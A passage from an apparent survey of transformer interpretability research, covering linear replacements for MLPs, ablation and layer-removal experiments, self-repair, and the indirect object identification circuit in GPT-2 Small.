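A linear map can fit a layer closely and still damage the model when it replaces that layer. In llama-160M, a small model with the same design as Meta's Llama, the best linear map explains 96% of the variance in layer 0's update, but using it raises perplexity from about 41 to about 117. The model seems to be sensitive to small errors in such an early layer. The variance explained can also overstate how linear a layer is. The 0.996 in GPT-2's layer 2 comes almost entirely from one direction with very large variance, and the linear map explains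 only 16% of the variance in the median output coordinate.

A linear map can also fit an MLP poorly and still raise perplexity only slightly when it replaces it. Whipp tested two MLPs in TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. The linear maps explained only 4% to 7% of the variance, hardly better than a constant, but they raised perplexity by only 2.9 to 5.1 points, from 19.8. A small rise in perplexity may therefore mean that the MLP is nearly linear, or just that the model can do without most of its update. To tell which, one has to compare the effect of using the linear map with the effect of deleting the MLP.

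### A few positions account for most of the cost

An average over positions can also hide how unevenly a model needs its nonlinearity. For each position, Balogh computed

δ = (loss with the surrogate) − (loss with the MLP)

where the loss is the surprise at the correct next token. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median δ was 0.003 and the 95th percentile was 0.45. If these are in natural-log units, as is usual, the surrogate lowers the correct token's probability by 0.3% at the median position and by 36% at the 95th percentile.

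Suppose that replacing an MLP with its linear surrogate raises the loss by 0.003 nats at 95 of every 100 positions and by 0.45 nats at the other five. The mean increase is 0.025 nats, nearly nine-tenths of which comes from those five positions. This raises perplexity by about 2.6%, close to the 1.6% to 2.5% that Balogh measured for single layers in this part of the model. The true distribution is more spread out and includes positions where the surrogate does better than the MLP. But a small average increase can include large increases at a few positions, and those may be the ones that matter to a safety monitor. Razzhigaev and colleagues found a similar long tail in the errors of linear fits to some layers of OPT-1.3B, and *LLM-Microscope* (2025) offers a tool that maps nonlinearity token by token.

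If most positions don't need the MLP, a gate could send only the others to it. Balogh's gate reads the MLP's input and chooses between the two:

output = Wx + b if g(x) > 0.5, otherwise MLP(x)

The simplest gate g is a logistic regression with d + 1 parameters, and larger gates did no better overall. In GPT-2 models, the gates sent 25% to 56% of positions to the surrogate while raising perplexity by less than 1%.

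This is the basis for the claim in Balogh's title that half the nonlinearity is wasted, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. The gate learns from examples that count every position with δ at or below the median as safe to linearize, which is half of all positions by construction. (The cutoff drops to the 25th percentile in layers where the surrogate almost never beats the MLP.) The share of positions that a gate sends to the surrogate therefore probably depends more on this cutoff than on the model. It averaged 40% in GPT-2 Medium and 42% in Pythia-160M, although linear surrogates do far more damage in Pythia-160M.

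The 1% limit isn't very demanding either. If using the surrogate at every position degrades the model by 2%, using it at a random 40% of positions should degrade it by about 0.8%. The gates did better than random choice, though. In layer 0 of GPT-2 Large, the gate sent 53.5% of positions to the surrogate with 0.43% degradation, against roughly 0.95% for a random choice. In layer 0 of Pythia-1B, it sent only 8.2% of positions to the surrogate, with 0.13% degradation against roughly 2%. The gates had little ability to tell the positions apart (an AUC of 0.54 to 0.61 in GPT-2 Medium), but avoiding even some of the positions where the surrogate does the most harm greatly reduces the degradation.

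A token's identity barely predicts how hard its position is to linearize, although the gates' decisions did correlate with whether the token was a function word such as "the" or "of". Balogh listed 221 tokens that were hard to linearize in layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium and looked for them in other Wikipedia articles. Of the 149 that appeared often enough, 47 were still hard to linearize, and for 40 the surrogate now did better than the MLP. The correlation between a token's average difficulty in the two sets of articles was 0.04, and between Wikipedia and fiction it was −0.06. A regression on 13 properties of each token, including its frequency and part of speech, explained at most 1.3% of the variation in δ.

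These correlations may be somewhat too low. Balogh averaged over as few as ten occurrences of a token, and the effects of the replacement are so skewed that one bad position can dominate the average. But a list of words clearly isn't enough to predict where the MLP's nonlinear computation matters, because it matters for the same word in some contexts and not in others.

### What the linear map misses

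The part of an MLP's update that a linear map can't reproduce doesn't seem to be a simple polynomial function. When Whipp added products of input features to the linear maps, the variance explained rose by less than one percentage point in most layers. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026), a companion paper on GPT-2 Small, Balogh fitted polynomials of up to degree 7 to the remainder at the most nonlinear positions. The polynomials explained at most 6% of the remainder in layer 9 and 26% in layer 11.

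Balogh proposes that the MLP in layer 11 acts more like a switch. Seven of its neurons are active at most ordinary positions, and an eighth fires mainly when those seven are silent. Removing the whole MLP raised perplexity by 10.1% at positions where all seven were active and by 43.3% where none were. Switching off the eighth neuron alone changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, so that neuron marks the positions where the MLP matters most but accounts for little of the MLP's effect there.

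Many of those positions were function words, which seems to conflict with the failure of the word lists. But the companion paper selects positions by the size of the nonlinear remainder, while the word lists select them by the effect on loss. The eight-neuron pattern also failed to appear in GPT-2 Medium and Large. Balogh calls the switching "binary routing", meaning a choice between ways of processing a token, not a movement of information.

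One can also keep the linear part of an MLP and learn the rest separately. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) describes substitutes for the MLPs of Pythia-160M in which only a few units are active at a time. Adding a linear path made the substitutes more accurate without making their units harder to interpret. This is consistent with an MLP being one linear map plus a nonlinear correction that varies with the input.

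### Cheap replacements do not add up

Replacing the MLP in any one middle layer of GPT-2 Medium with a linear map raises perplexity by 1.6% to 2.5%. When Balogh replaced the MLPs in layers 4 to 15 all at once, perplexity rose by 246%. If the single-layer increases had simply compounded, the total increase would have been between 21% and 34%.

Replacing several MLPs at once probably causes two problems. A surrogate fitted to the intact model's activations receives different inputs once earlier layers have changed. And when only one MLP is linear, the others may compensate for some of its errors, but they can't if they are linear too. So the single-layer figures show only that the model can work without the nonlinearity in any one of these MLPs, not in all of them at once.

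With the 12 surrogates, 300 steps of fine-tuning cut the perplexity increase from 246% to 72%. Balogh then replaced only the MLPs in layers 10 to 13, keeping the surrogates fixed while the rest of the model trained on Wikipedia text. Perplexity was 17.9% above the original model's before training and 10.2% below it after 2,000 steps. Balogh concludes that the original MLPs in these layers were "actively harmful".

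In the control experiment, however, ordinary fine-tuning of the unmodified model lowered perplexity by 14.8%. The version with four linear layers lowered it by only 13.5%, even after further training, so most or all of its improvement came from training on Wikipedia, and the nonlinear MLPs were slightly better than their replacements. Whipp found the same on a smaller scale when fine-tuning GPT-2's original MLP in layer 1 lowered perplexity by 20.7 points, while fine-tuning a linear map in its place lowered it by 6.9.

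Only a gated version beat the control. Balogh gave each of the four layers a gate that blended the MLP with its surrogate, and trained the gates for 3,000 more steps with everything else frozen. Perplexity ended 17.3% below the original model's, and the surrogates received 64% of the weight on average. This is some evidence that the layers work better with less nonlinearity at some positions. But the gated model keeps all the original MLPs and adds the surrogates and 262,000 gate parameters, so part of its lead over the control could come from extra capacity.

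Perplexity also rose on a second corpus, LAMBADA, which consists of passages from fiction. The increase was 38.6% with the four fixed surrogates and 19.7% with the gates. Balogh attributes this to fine-tuning on Wikipedia rather than to the linear maps. However, the increase was already 36.7% before any fine-tuning, twice the increase on Wikipedia text at the same point. The surrogates, which came from Wikipedia activations, seem to fit other kinds of text less well.

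### Larger models with gated MLPs

GPT-2 dates from 2019 and the Pythia models from 2023, and none of those Balogh tested has more than 2.8 billion parameters. Many newer models, including the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, also use a different kind of MLP, which multiplies two sets of numbers together:

MLP(x) = W₃(σ(W₁x) ⊙ W₂x)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Unlike GPT-2's MLPs, a gated MLP would be nonlinear even without its activation function, because it would still multiply W₁x by W₂x.

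There is little direct evidence on gated MLPs. Whipp's llama-160M has them, and linear maps explained between 37% and 98% of the variance in its layers, a range not very different from GPT-2's. In TinyLlama, a larger model with gated MLPs, linear maps explained only 4% to 7%, but the true figure could be considerably higher. The maps had 2,048 inputs and at most about 30,000 tokens of data, and for the median output coordinate they did worse on held-out text than a constant would have, which is a sign of overfitting. The result therefore doesn't establish that larger gated MLPs are far less linear.

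Researchers trying to make models more efficient have tested linear maps in much larger models, though they replaced attention layers or whole blocks (an attention layer and its MLP) rather than MLPs alone. In *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025) fitted the maps by least squares on 256 text samples and used them without fine-tuning. They compared the maps with deleting the same number of layers or blocks. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's average score on eight benchmarks.

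| Parts replaced, of 32 | Linear map | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2 | 70.2 |
| 8 attention layers | 69.8 | 69.8 |
| 12 attention layers | 69.1 | 67.9 |
| 16 attention layers | 62.5 | 55.2 |
| 4 blocks | 67.2 | 64.3 |
| 8 blocks | 59.3 | 40.2 |
| 12 blocks | 50.4 | 43.9 |

Replacing the first eight attention layers with linear maps worked no better than removing them. The maps' success there shows that the model barely needs those layers for the benchmarks, and doesn't show that the layers are linear. With eight blocks replaced, the model scored 19 points higher than with eight removed, so the maps reproduce something the blocks contribute, but it still scored 11 points below the original. The comparison isn't exact, because the two methods use different rules to select which components to replace. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing 32 of the 80 attention layers left the average score unchanged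 at 76.0, while replacing 54 lowered it to 65.4.

The average scores again obscure differences between tests. Replacing 16 attention layers in the 8B model lowered its score on a test of everyday physical reasoning from 81.4 to 77.0, but lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 65.1 to 39.1.

*ReplaceMe* (Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues, 2025) replaces a run of consecutive blocks with a single matrix. With a quarter of its blocks replaced, Llama 3 8B Instruct kept 91% of its average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks, but its perplexity on LAMBADA rose from 3.1 to 15.9. Deleting blocks without adding a matrix raised perplexity to over 2,000.

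The 91% figure also overstates how much performance the model kept, because guessing alone would score about 38% on these benchmarks. Accuracy fell from 70% to 63%, so the model kept a little under four-fifths of its advantage over guessing. When Shopkhoev and colleagues removed half the blocks, average accuracy was 38.6%, about the same as guessing.

### Linear does not mean routing

The attention results also show why a successful linear replacement isn't evidence of routing in the everyday sense of moving information. An attention layer reads from other positions, but the linear map that Erdogan and colleagues put in its place reads only from its own, so it moves no information between positions. If the model works equally well afterward, those benchmarks didn't require whatever the layer carried between positions.

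Like an MLP, a linear surrogate moves nothing between positions, but it can change the information at each position. A matrix can erase a feature, merge two features into one, or turn "France" into "Paris", as in the capital heads. When a surrogate works, we can safely conclude that the MLP's useful output was already linearly readable from its input on most of the text tested. Determining whether the MLP acts as a mover in a particular behavior requires a causal test, because average perplexity doesn't measure this.

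Calling a computation "linear" is a weaker claim still when the matrix may change with the input. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a method for writing Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 as linear maps that reproduce the model's computation for a given input. In a gated MLP, the method fixes σ(W₁x) at its value for that input, so that only W₂x varies. In the same way, x² equals 3 times x at x = 3 and 5 times x at x = 5, so it is "linear" at every point if the multiplier may change. Balogh's surrogates can fail because they have to use the same matrix for every token.

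## Removing or freezing attention and MLPs

Removing a layer is a harsher test than replacing it with a linear surrogate, which still does part of the layer's work. Attention and MLPs can both be tested this way. Removal measures how much a trained model depends on a component, which can differ greatly from how much of the answer that component computes.

### Removing updates from one depth onward

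Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, compared both kinds of layer in Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers. They chose a starting layer k and set either all attention updates or all MLP updates to zero from there to the last layer, at every position. Then they checked where the intact model's top next token stood in the damaged model's ranking. The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so chance would give a rank of about 25,000. For the prompt "It would be a good idea to use this technique when", the ranks were:

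| Removal starts at layer | Rank without attention | Rank without MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 346 | 29,138 |
| 1 | 7 | 29 |
| 4 | 8 | 112 |
| 6 | 13 | 12 |
| 10 | 9 | 2 |
| 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 23 | 1 | 1 |

The token ranks no higher than a random one without any MLPs, but it ranks 346th without any attention, even though the model can then use only the word "when" at the last position. The prompt may partly explain why removing attention has a small effect, since one can make a fair guess at what follows "when" without reading the rest.

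Most of the gap comes from the first few layers. Keeping only the first MLP improves the rank from 29,138 to 29, which fits Balogh's finding that linearizing the layer 0 MLP did by far the most damage in Pythia-2.8B. From layer 6 onward, removing attention and removing MLPs damage the rank by similar amounts, and at layer 10 removing attention does more damage. Late MLPs still affect how confident the model is. Removing them from layer 12 onward changed the entropy of the prediction (how widely the model spreads its probability) by 5.0, compared with 0.6 for attention.

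Nishikawa and colleagues also stopped attention at every position except the last and measured how the predictions at those positions changed. In a sentence about neural networks, stopping attention at layer 12 changed the entropy of the prediction after "recognition" by 0.5 and after "symbolic", the next word, by 2.4. The change after "symbolic" didn't fall below 0.5 until they stopped attention at layer 18 instead. Positions in the same text seem to finish collecting information at different depths.

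Nishikawa and colleagues conclude that attention mainly steers the model toward an output and MLPs then refine it. This is plausible, but they tested only one small model on two prompts and set no fixed tolerance for counting an output as unchanged. They also point out that zeroing an update can push the residual stream into states it rarely reaches in normal use, so some of the damage may come from giving later layers unusual inputs.

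### Dropping layers from larger models

Engineers have run similar experiments on much larger models to make them faster. *What Matters in Transformers?* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama-3-70B performed about as well with half its attention layers removed. A later version of the study, *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, reports a 43.4% speedup for the same model, with a 1.8% drop in performance.

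Removing MLPs lowers accuracy more than removing attention layers. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) quotes the later version's results for Mistral 7B. The model's average accuracy fell from 0.703 to 0.697 without eight attention layers and to 0.534 without eight MLPs. For a Llama model, accuracy fell from 0.682 to 0.681 without the attention layers and to 0.619 without the MLPs. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Siddiqui and colleagues, in which removing four MLPs lowered Mistral's MMLU score from over 0.6 to below 0.3, while removing up to 12 attention layers left it above 0.6.

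These comparisons are uneven because eight MLPs are a much larger part of the model than eight attention layers. In Mistral 7B, an MLP has about 176 million parameters and an attention layer about 42 million. The method also picks the least important layers to remove. It runs the model on a small sample of text, computes the cosine similarity between each layer's input and output, and removes the layers with the highest similarity first. A model that works without half its attention layers may therefore still depend heavily on the other half. *First Attentions Last* (2025) reports perplexities above 1,000 in experiments that removed entire attention layers from three Llama models. Removing the first attention layer alone did up to 7.9 times as much damage as removing a later one.

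The result reverses for text retrieval. E5-Mistral is a version of Mistral 7B that turns a text into a single vector for search. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025) found that dropping 16 of its attention layers brought retrieval scores close to zero on several datasets, while dropping 16 MLPs left moderate scores on many. Whether attention is redundant thus depends on the task as well as the model. Retrieval may require more movement between positions than choosing the next word does, because a search vector has to summarize the whole text at one position. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy in Large Language Models* found a similar dependence for whole blocks. Different objectives for choosing which blocks to drop gave qualitatively different patterns across three model families, so there may be no single ranking of layers by importance.

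Removing layers can also do damage that accuracy doesn't measure. Tropeano and colleagues removed up to 16 attention layers from five models, including Llama-3 8B and Qwen-3 8B. They measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and how faithfully standard explanation methods identified the words behind a prediction. Both often got worse while accuracy held steady. Accuracy also sometimes changed in unexpected ways. For example, removing one attention layer from Llama-2 7B raised its score on a set of film reviews from 62% to 78%. The removal probably corrected a bias toward one of the two answers, since it's hard to see how a layer's share of the model's computation could usefully be called negative.

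### What to put in a removed component's place

"Removing" a component always means giving later layers something else to read, and the measured importance depends on what that is. Researchers use five main replacements:

- Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero.
- Mean ablation uses its average output over many prompts.
- Resample ablation uses its output on another prompt, chosen at random.
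- Counterfactual ablation uses its output on a matched prompt that differs only in the detail under study, such as a name.
- Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced the last of these. Write M(X) for the model's output on prompt X, M(X, a) for its output when the component's value is a, and L for the loss between the two. The optimal constant is

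a* = argminₐ E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

and the component's importance is the average loss that remains when its value is a*. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

*Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* argues that replacing a component's output does damage in two ways. It deletes the component's information about the prompt, and it can also insert false information, which the paper calls spoofing. For example, if a head's output is replaced with its output from another prompt, later layers may process the text as if it were about someone else. Only the damage from deletion measures how much the model needed the component. Optimal ablation keeps spoofing to a minimum by replacing the output with the constant that gives the lowest loss. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage. Resample ablation, for instance,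 averages the loss over many constants, and that average can't be lower than the loss at the best constant.

The choice of ablation method greatly affects how important a component appears. Li and Janson measured every attention head and MLP in GPT-2 Small on a task that requires completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 33% of the damage under mean ablation, 18% of that under resample ablation and 11% of that under zero ablation. Judged against optimal ablation, zero ablation overstated the typical component's importance about ninefold.

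The choice of ablation method also affected which components looked important. Li and Janson treat counterfactual ablation as the best of the older methods, because a matched prompt inserts little that conflicts with the rest of the text. Its ranking of components correlated at 0.91 with the ranking from optimal ablation, 0.83 with that from mean ablation and 0.59 with that from zero ablation. However, *TinySQL* (Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues, 2025) found zero ablation more informative than mean ablation in small models that write database queries.

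The choice also matters in the toy model from the first section, where a neuron combines a feature at position B with one that a head brings there. Zero ablation of the head lowers the neuron's output from 1.0 to 0. If the four combinations of features are equally common, the head's average update is (0.45, 0.05), so mean ablation brings B to (0.45, 1.05) and lowers the neuron's output to 0.5. The head's measured importance is therefore 100% with zero ablation and 50% with mean ablation.

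One can also remove only attention's movement of information between positions. Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, made every position in a layer attend only to itself. They chose this over zeroing the attention updates because zeroing can make models produce gibberish. The layer still applies its value-output maps, so it can turn "France" into "Paris" at the position that holds "France", but it can't carry either word to another position. Of the interventions in this section, this comes closest to removing what the position test counts as routing.

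When Menta and colleagues did this to single layers in the last quarter of GPT-Neo-1.3B, the model recited much less memorized training text, while its benchmark scores hardly changed. A late attention layer can therefore look redundant on benchmarks but still matter for a behavior they don't test.

### Shares that add up to 200%, or to nothing

In the toy model, zeroing either the head or the neuron destroys the entire output, so their shares add up to 200%. Mean ablation gives shares of 50% for the head and 72.5% for the neuron, which don't add up to 100% either.

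To see when shares do add up, write f for the output with both components present, f_head and f_neuron for the output with only the named one present, and f₀ for the output with neither. The two losses are f − f_neuron and f − f_head. Their sum equals the total loss f − f₀ only if

f − f_head − f_neuron + f₀ = 0

The left side measures how much the components depend on each other. In the toy model it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, the whole output. The Shapley value from game theory makes the shares add up to 100% by averaging over both orders of removal, which gives the head and the neuron 50% each. But any two components that are useless without each other would get 50% each, whatever they do, so this split doesn't measure how much of the computation is routing.

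Trained models show the same excess. Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, trained one-layer transformers to add 7 to three-digit numbers. Their standard model got every digit right. Zeroing attention lowered its accuracy by 67.7 percentage points, and zeroing the MLP lowered it by 88.1. These losses add up to 155.8 points, which is more than the model's full accuracy of 100%.

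Removing attention and the MLP together can also raise perplexity by more than the sum of the separate increases. *ShortGPT* (2024) reports that Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 7.60 intact, 7.65 without the last layer's attention, 12.35 without its MLP and 13.37 without either. The separate increases add up to 4.80, but removing both adds 5.77, so attention matters more in this layer once the MLP is gone.

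A common reason for such shortfalls is self-repair, in which later components compensate for a removed one. To measure it, compare two numbers. The direct effect D is what the component itself adds to the answer's logit, as in direct logit attribution. The total effect T is how far the logit really falls when we remove the component and let all later layers recompute. The repaired share is

(D − T) / D

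If a head adds 3.0 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 1.0, the rest of the model has compensated for 67% of the head's contribution.

The final layer normalization causes some repair without any backup component. Suppose that the final vector is (3, 4), that its first number counts toward the answer, and that normalization divides the vector by its length, 5. The answer then scores 3/5 = 0.60. If one head contributed 1 of the 3, its direct effect is 1/5 = 0.20, and subtracting that would leave a score of 0.40. But if the head is removed and later layers do nothing differently, the vector becomes (2, 4), its length falls to 4.47, and the answer scores 0.45. Dividing by the smaller length has repaired about 24% of the loss.

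Other repair comes from components that are idle until something goes wrong. We can add one to the toy model by having a neuron in the next layer compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1 − y), where y is the first neuron's output. In the intact model this is always 0, because y already equals ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). If we zero the first neuron, y becomes 0 and the second neuron produces exactly the missing output. Removing either neuron alone now leaves the result unchanged, while removing both destroys it. The same computation that scored 100% before now scores 0%, only because the model has a spare. Real models also have such spares, including the backup heads in the name-completion task that Li and Janson used.

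Self-repair makes single removals hard to interpret. When Belrose and colleagues deleted one whole layer at a time, perplexity hardly rose except when they deleted the first. This could mean that each of the later layers contributes little, or that the remaining layers compensate when one is deleted. Perplexity measures only the total effect, so it can't show which explanation is right. The same doubt applies to Balogh's replacements of single MLPs.

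### Freezing parts before training

Removing parts of a trained model shows which ones it needs. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) instead tests what small Llama-style models can learn when some parts are frozen at their random starting values and everything else is trained.

| Model | What stays random | Retrieval | Memorization, bits per parameter | Log perplexity, Wikipedia text |
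|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 100% | 2.98 | 2.78 |
| Frozen-QK | Query and key matrices | 97% | 2.25 | 3.07 |
| Frozen-MLP | All MLP matrices | 100% | 1.13 | Not reported |
| MixiT | The attention pattern itself | 11% | 2.18 | 3.73 |

In the retrieval task, the model reads up to 30 pairs of symbols, then sees the first symbol of one pair and must give the second. A random MLP doesn't hurt performance here. MixiT's mixing weights are random numbers that stay the same for every text, so it still moves information between positions but can't select what to move based on the text. It gets 11% right, which is no better than picking one of the listed answers at random (about 13%).

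Frozen-QK's attention patterns still depend on the text, and the model still learns where to attend, even though its query-key map is random and fixed. The vectors that the map compares come from embeddings and earlier layers that do train, so the model can learn to write information in directions that the random matrix happens to match. Dong and colleagues found an induction head in their retrieval model that had formed this way, and they conclude that induction heads don't require learnable attention weights. But the experiment doesn't show that a model can do without routing, and MixiT's failure on the same task suggests that routing is necessary.

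When Dong and colleagues increased the number of pairs to search, Frozen-QK's accuracy fell sooner than the standard model's. Assuming the reported log perplexities use natural logarithms, as is usual, Frozen-QK's perplexity was 34% higher than the standard model's on Wikipedia text and 12% higher on educational web pages, where their log perplexities were 3.16 and 3.05. MixiT's perplexity was more than twice the standard model's on both.

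For the memorization task, Dong and colleagues generated 512² (about 262,000) random pairs of keys and values. Each value is one of 512 numbers and so carries 9 bits. They calculated

bits per parameter = 9 × 512² × accuracy / number of trainable parameters

Freezing the MLPs reduces accuracy the most, to 19%, compared with 69% for Frozen-QK and 67% for MixiT. (The paper's text swaps the bits-per-parameter figures for Frozen-MLP and Frozen-QK, but the table's figures match the formula.) The standard model recalled every pair, so its capacity may be higher than 2.98 bits per parameter.

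Memorization also depends on attention. Training the query and key matrices in Frozen-QK adds 66,048 trainable parameters and raises accuracy from 69% to 100%. The model memorizes about 731,000 more bits, or 11 for each added parameter, far above its average of 3. The added parameters can hardly store all these bits themselves. They probably help the MLPs store more, which supports Dong and colleagues' conclusion that attention and MLPs "collaborate" on memorization.

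Some tasks don't require the model to choose what information to move. MixiT added ten-digit numbers without error and classified reviews as positive or negative with 92.6% accuracy, slightly better than the standard model's 90.6%. A fixed random mixture is enough for both tasks because the digits to be added together are always in the same places, and a review's tone shows in its words taken together.

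### Training without MLPs

Random MLPs still supply nonlinear features that the rest of the model can learn to use. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues, 2026) left MLPs out entirely. It trained a model with 20 attention layers and 24 million parameters on 105 billion tokens, mostly synthetic text with worked reasoning, and compared it with three ordinary transformers. The last column shows how much lower each ordinary model's average loss was.

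| What the ordinary model has in common | Layers | Parameters | Advantage (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 20 | 87 million | 0.470 |
| Training compute | 9 | 43 million | 0.263 |
| Parameter count | 4 | 24 million | 0.006 |

Leaving out the MLPs raises perplexity by 60% at equal depth, but by only about 0.6% at an equal number of parameters. The second figure was nearly the same in the two cleanest pairs of training runs. In a third pair, the attention-only model did better, but the ordinary model had become unstable near the end of training.

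This contrasts with the removal experiments, where removing a few MLPs can ruin a model's performance. A model trained with MLPs learns to rely on them, but one trained without them can learn to do much of the same work in its other components. In attention-only models, attention both moves information and does most of the transforming, since nearly all the nonlinear computation happens in computing the attention patterns.

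The remaining gap is largest where the preceding text gives little help in predicting the next token. By the end of training, the attention-only model was ahead on answers and reasoning steps, and behind only on the opening questions of documents, by 0.038 nats per token. Both models had seen nearly all the documents in this comparison during training. Ndubuaku and colleagues had wrongly predicted that the gap would be largest on answers that require memorized facts. From these results, they predicted a gap of 0.02 to 0.05 nats on ordinary web text, where context helps less, and then measured 0.040.

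In ordinary models, the MLP's output matrix spreads its weight over more and more directions for most of training. In attention-only models, attention's output matrix does this instead, which suggests that attention stores what the MLPs would have stored.

None of these models has more than 87 million parameters, and at equal parameter counts the attention-only model needs about twice the computation per token. MLPs can also replace some attention layers. *ShishuLM* (2025) reports that small language models matched the original design's perplexity when a third of their attention layers were removed before training and extra MLPs were added to make up the lost parameters. Models with fewer than about half the original attention layers did clearly worse.

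### Sparse MLPs shift work into attention

A model's designers can move work between modules without removing either. Many recent large models use a mixture of experts, which splits each MLP into several smaller ones and uses a gate to send each token to only one or a few of them. Engineers call this "routing" too, but it selects a computation and moves nothing between positions. Smithline and Mascioli tested how a mixture of experts affects attention in their one-layer addition models. Every intact version got all the digits right. They then zeroed either attention or the MLP and averaged the results over five training runs.

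| MLP design | Accuracy without attention | Accuracy without MLP |
|---|---|---|
| One full-width MLP | 32.3% | 11.9% |
| One MLP, a quarter as wide | 19.8% | 23.7% |
| Four experts, learned gate | 16.8% | 44.3% |
| Four experts, random gate | 15.8% | 49.1% |

With the full-width MLP, attention alone does little better than guessing, which would get about 10% of the digits right. With four experts, it gets 44% right, although the experts together have about as many parameters as the full-width MLP. Direct logit attribution on the intact models also shows attention contributing more with experts, about 60% of the correct answer's logit compared with about 40% with the full-width MLP.

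The quarter-width MLP gives each token as much capacity as a single expert, and it accounts for about 12 of the 32 percentage points between the full-width MLP and the experts. Smithline and Mascioli attribute the other 21 or so to splitting tokens among experts. The split doesn't need to be learned, since a gate frozen at random values did at least as well. Sending each token to two experts instead of one lowered accuracy without the MLP to 18.7%.

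When Smithline and Mascioli froze attention at random values and trained the rest, the experts learned the addition perfectly. The experts are therefore capable of the task, and work shifts away from them because training divides it differently when each token has less MLP to use.

How much work shifts from the MLP to attention also depends on whether attention can do that work. On addition modulo 113, which needs more nonlinear computation, the model with experts was only 7.5% accurate without its MLP, compared with 1.3% for the standard design. On a counting task, attention carried more of the signal in the model with experts, but accuracy without the MLP stayed near chance for every design.

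## Indirect object identification, a behavior traced mainly to attention heads

Removing a component shows whether a behavior depends on it, but not what the component passed on or which later component used it. To find that out, researchers trace one behavior at a time. In the best-known example, GPT-2 Small has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained most of this behavior with 26 attention heads and no MLPs. The answer is already in the prompt, so the model can route it to the output, but it also has to work out which name to copy, and it can't do the task without its MLPs.

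Wang and colleagues scored the model by the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 generated sentences, and the correct name had a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time.

### Path patching

Ordinary patching changes a component's output for every later component that reads it. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, passes the change along one connection only. It needs two prompts. One is the original sentence, and the other has the same wording but three unrelated names, so that no name repeats ("When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to"). To measure how a head h affects a receiver R, such as the query of a later head:

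1. Run the model on both prompts and save every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt again, but give h its output from the second prompt. Hold all other heads at their saved original outputs and let the MLPs recompute. Record the input that R would now receive.
3. Run the original prompt once more, insert the recorded input at R, and let everything after R recompute.
4. Subtract the original logit difference from the new one, and average over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

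A large drop means R depends on what h carries. Because step 2 holds the other heads fixed, the change can't reach R through a third head. Wang and colleagues first used the final residual stream as R to identify the heads that write the answer directly. They then looked for the heads that influence those heads, and worked backward from there.

### From a repeated name to the answer

The 26 heads fall into seven classes. In the order in which they act on the example sentence, with the backups last, they are:

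| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token, "went" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and write the first one's position |
| Induction | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to "went" and write the same position |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Attend from the last token to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
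| Name mover | 3 | Attend from the last token to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

The evidence is strongest for the name movers, which on average put 59% of their attention on the right name. To check that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, Wang and colleagues applied each head's value-output map, then the unembedding, to the vectors of many names. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

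The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") tell the name movers where not to look. They do this with two signals, one for which name repeats and one for where that name first stood. Wang and colleagues separated the signals by giving these heads their outputs from altered sentences. The results roughly fit

logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

where P is 1 if the position signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed, and T is 1, 0 or −1 for an intact, random or reversed name signal. With both reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model chose "John" about as firmly as it had chosen "Mary". Position matters more than identity, which means the heads mostly pass on a pointer to the name instead of the name itself. The formula has since become part of *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods.

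The pointer comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs from sentences with a different position signal. The resulting drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as the drop from doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but keeping the positions had less than 8% of that effect.

### How complete the circuit is

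Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways. To test faithfulness, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output on the three-name sentences. The logit difference fell by 0.46, leaving 87% of its original value.

However, a smaller circuit of 13 heads did better on this test, coming within 0.1 of the full model, even though it leaves out the backup and negative name movers, which the model can use. Wang and colleagues also removed all three name movers from the model, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over. They suspected that the model had developed backup heads because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Informal tests also found some compensation in GPT-Neo, which was reportedly trained without dropout.

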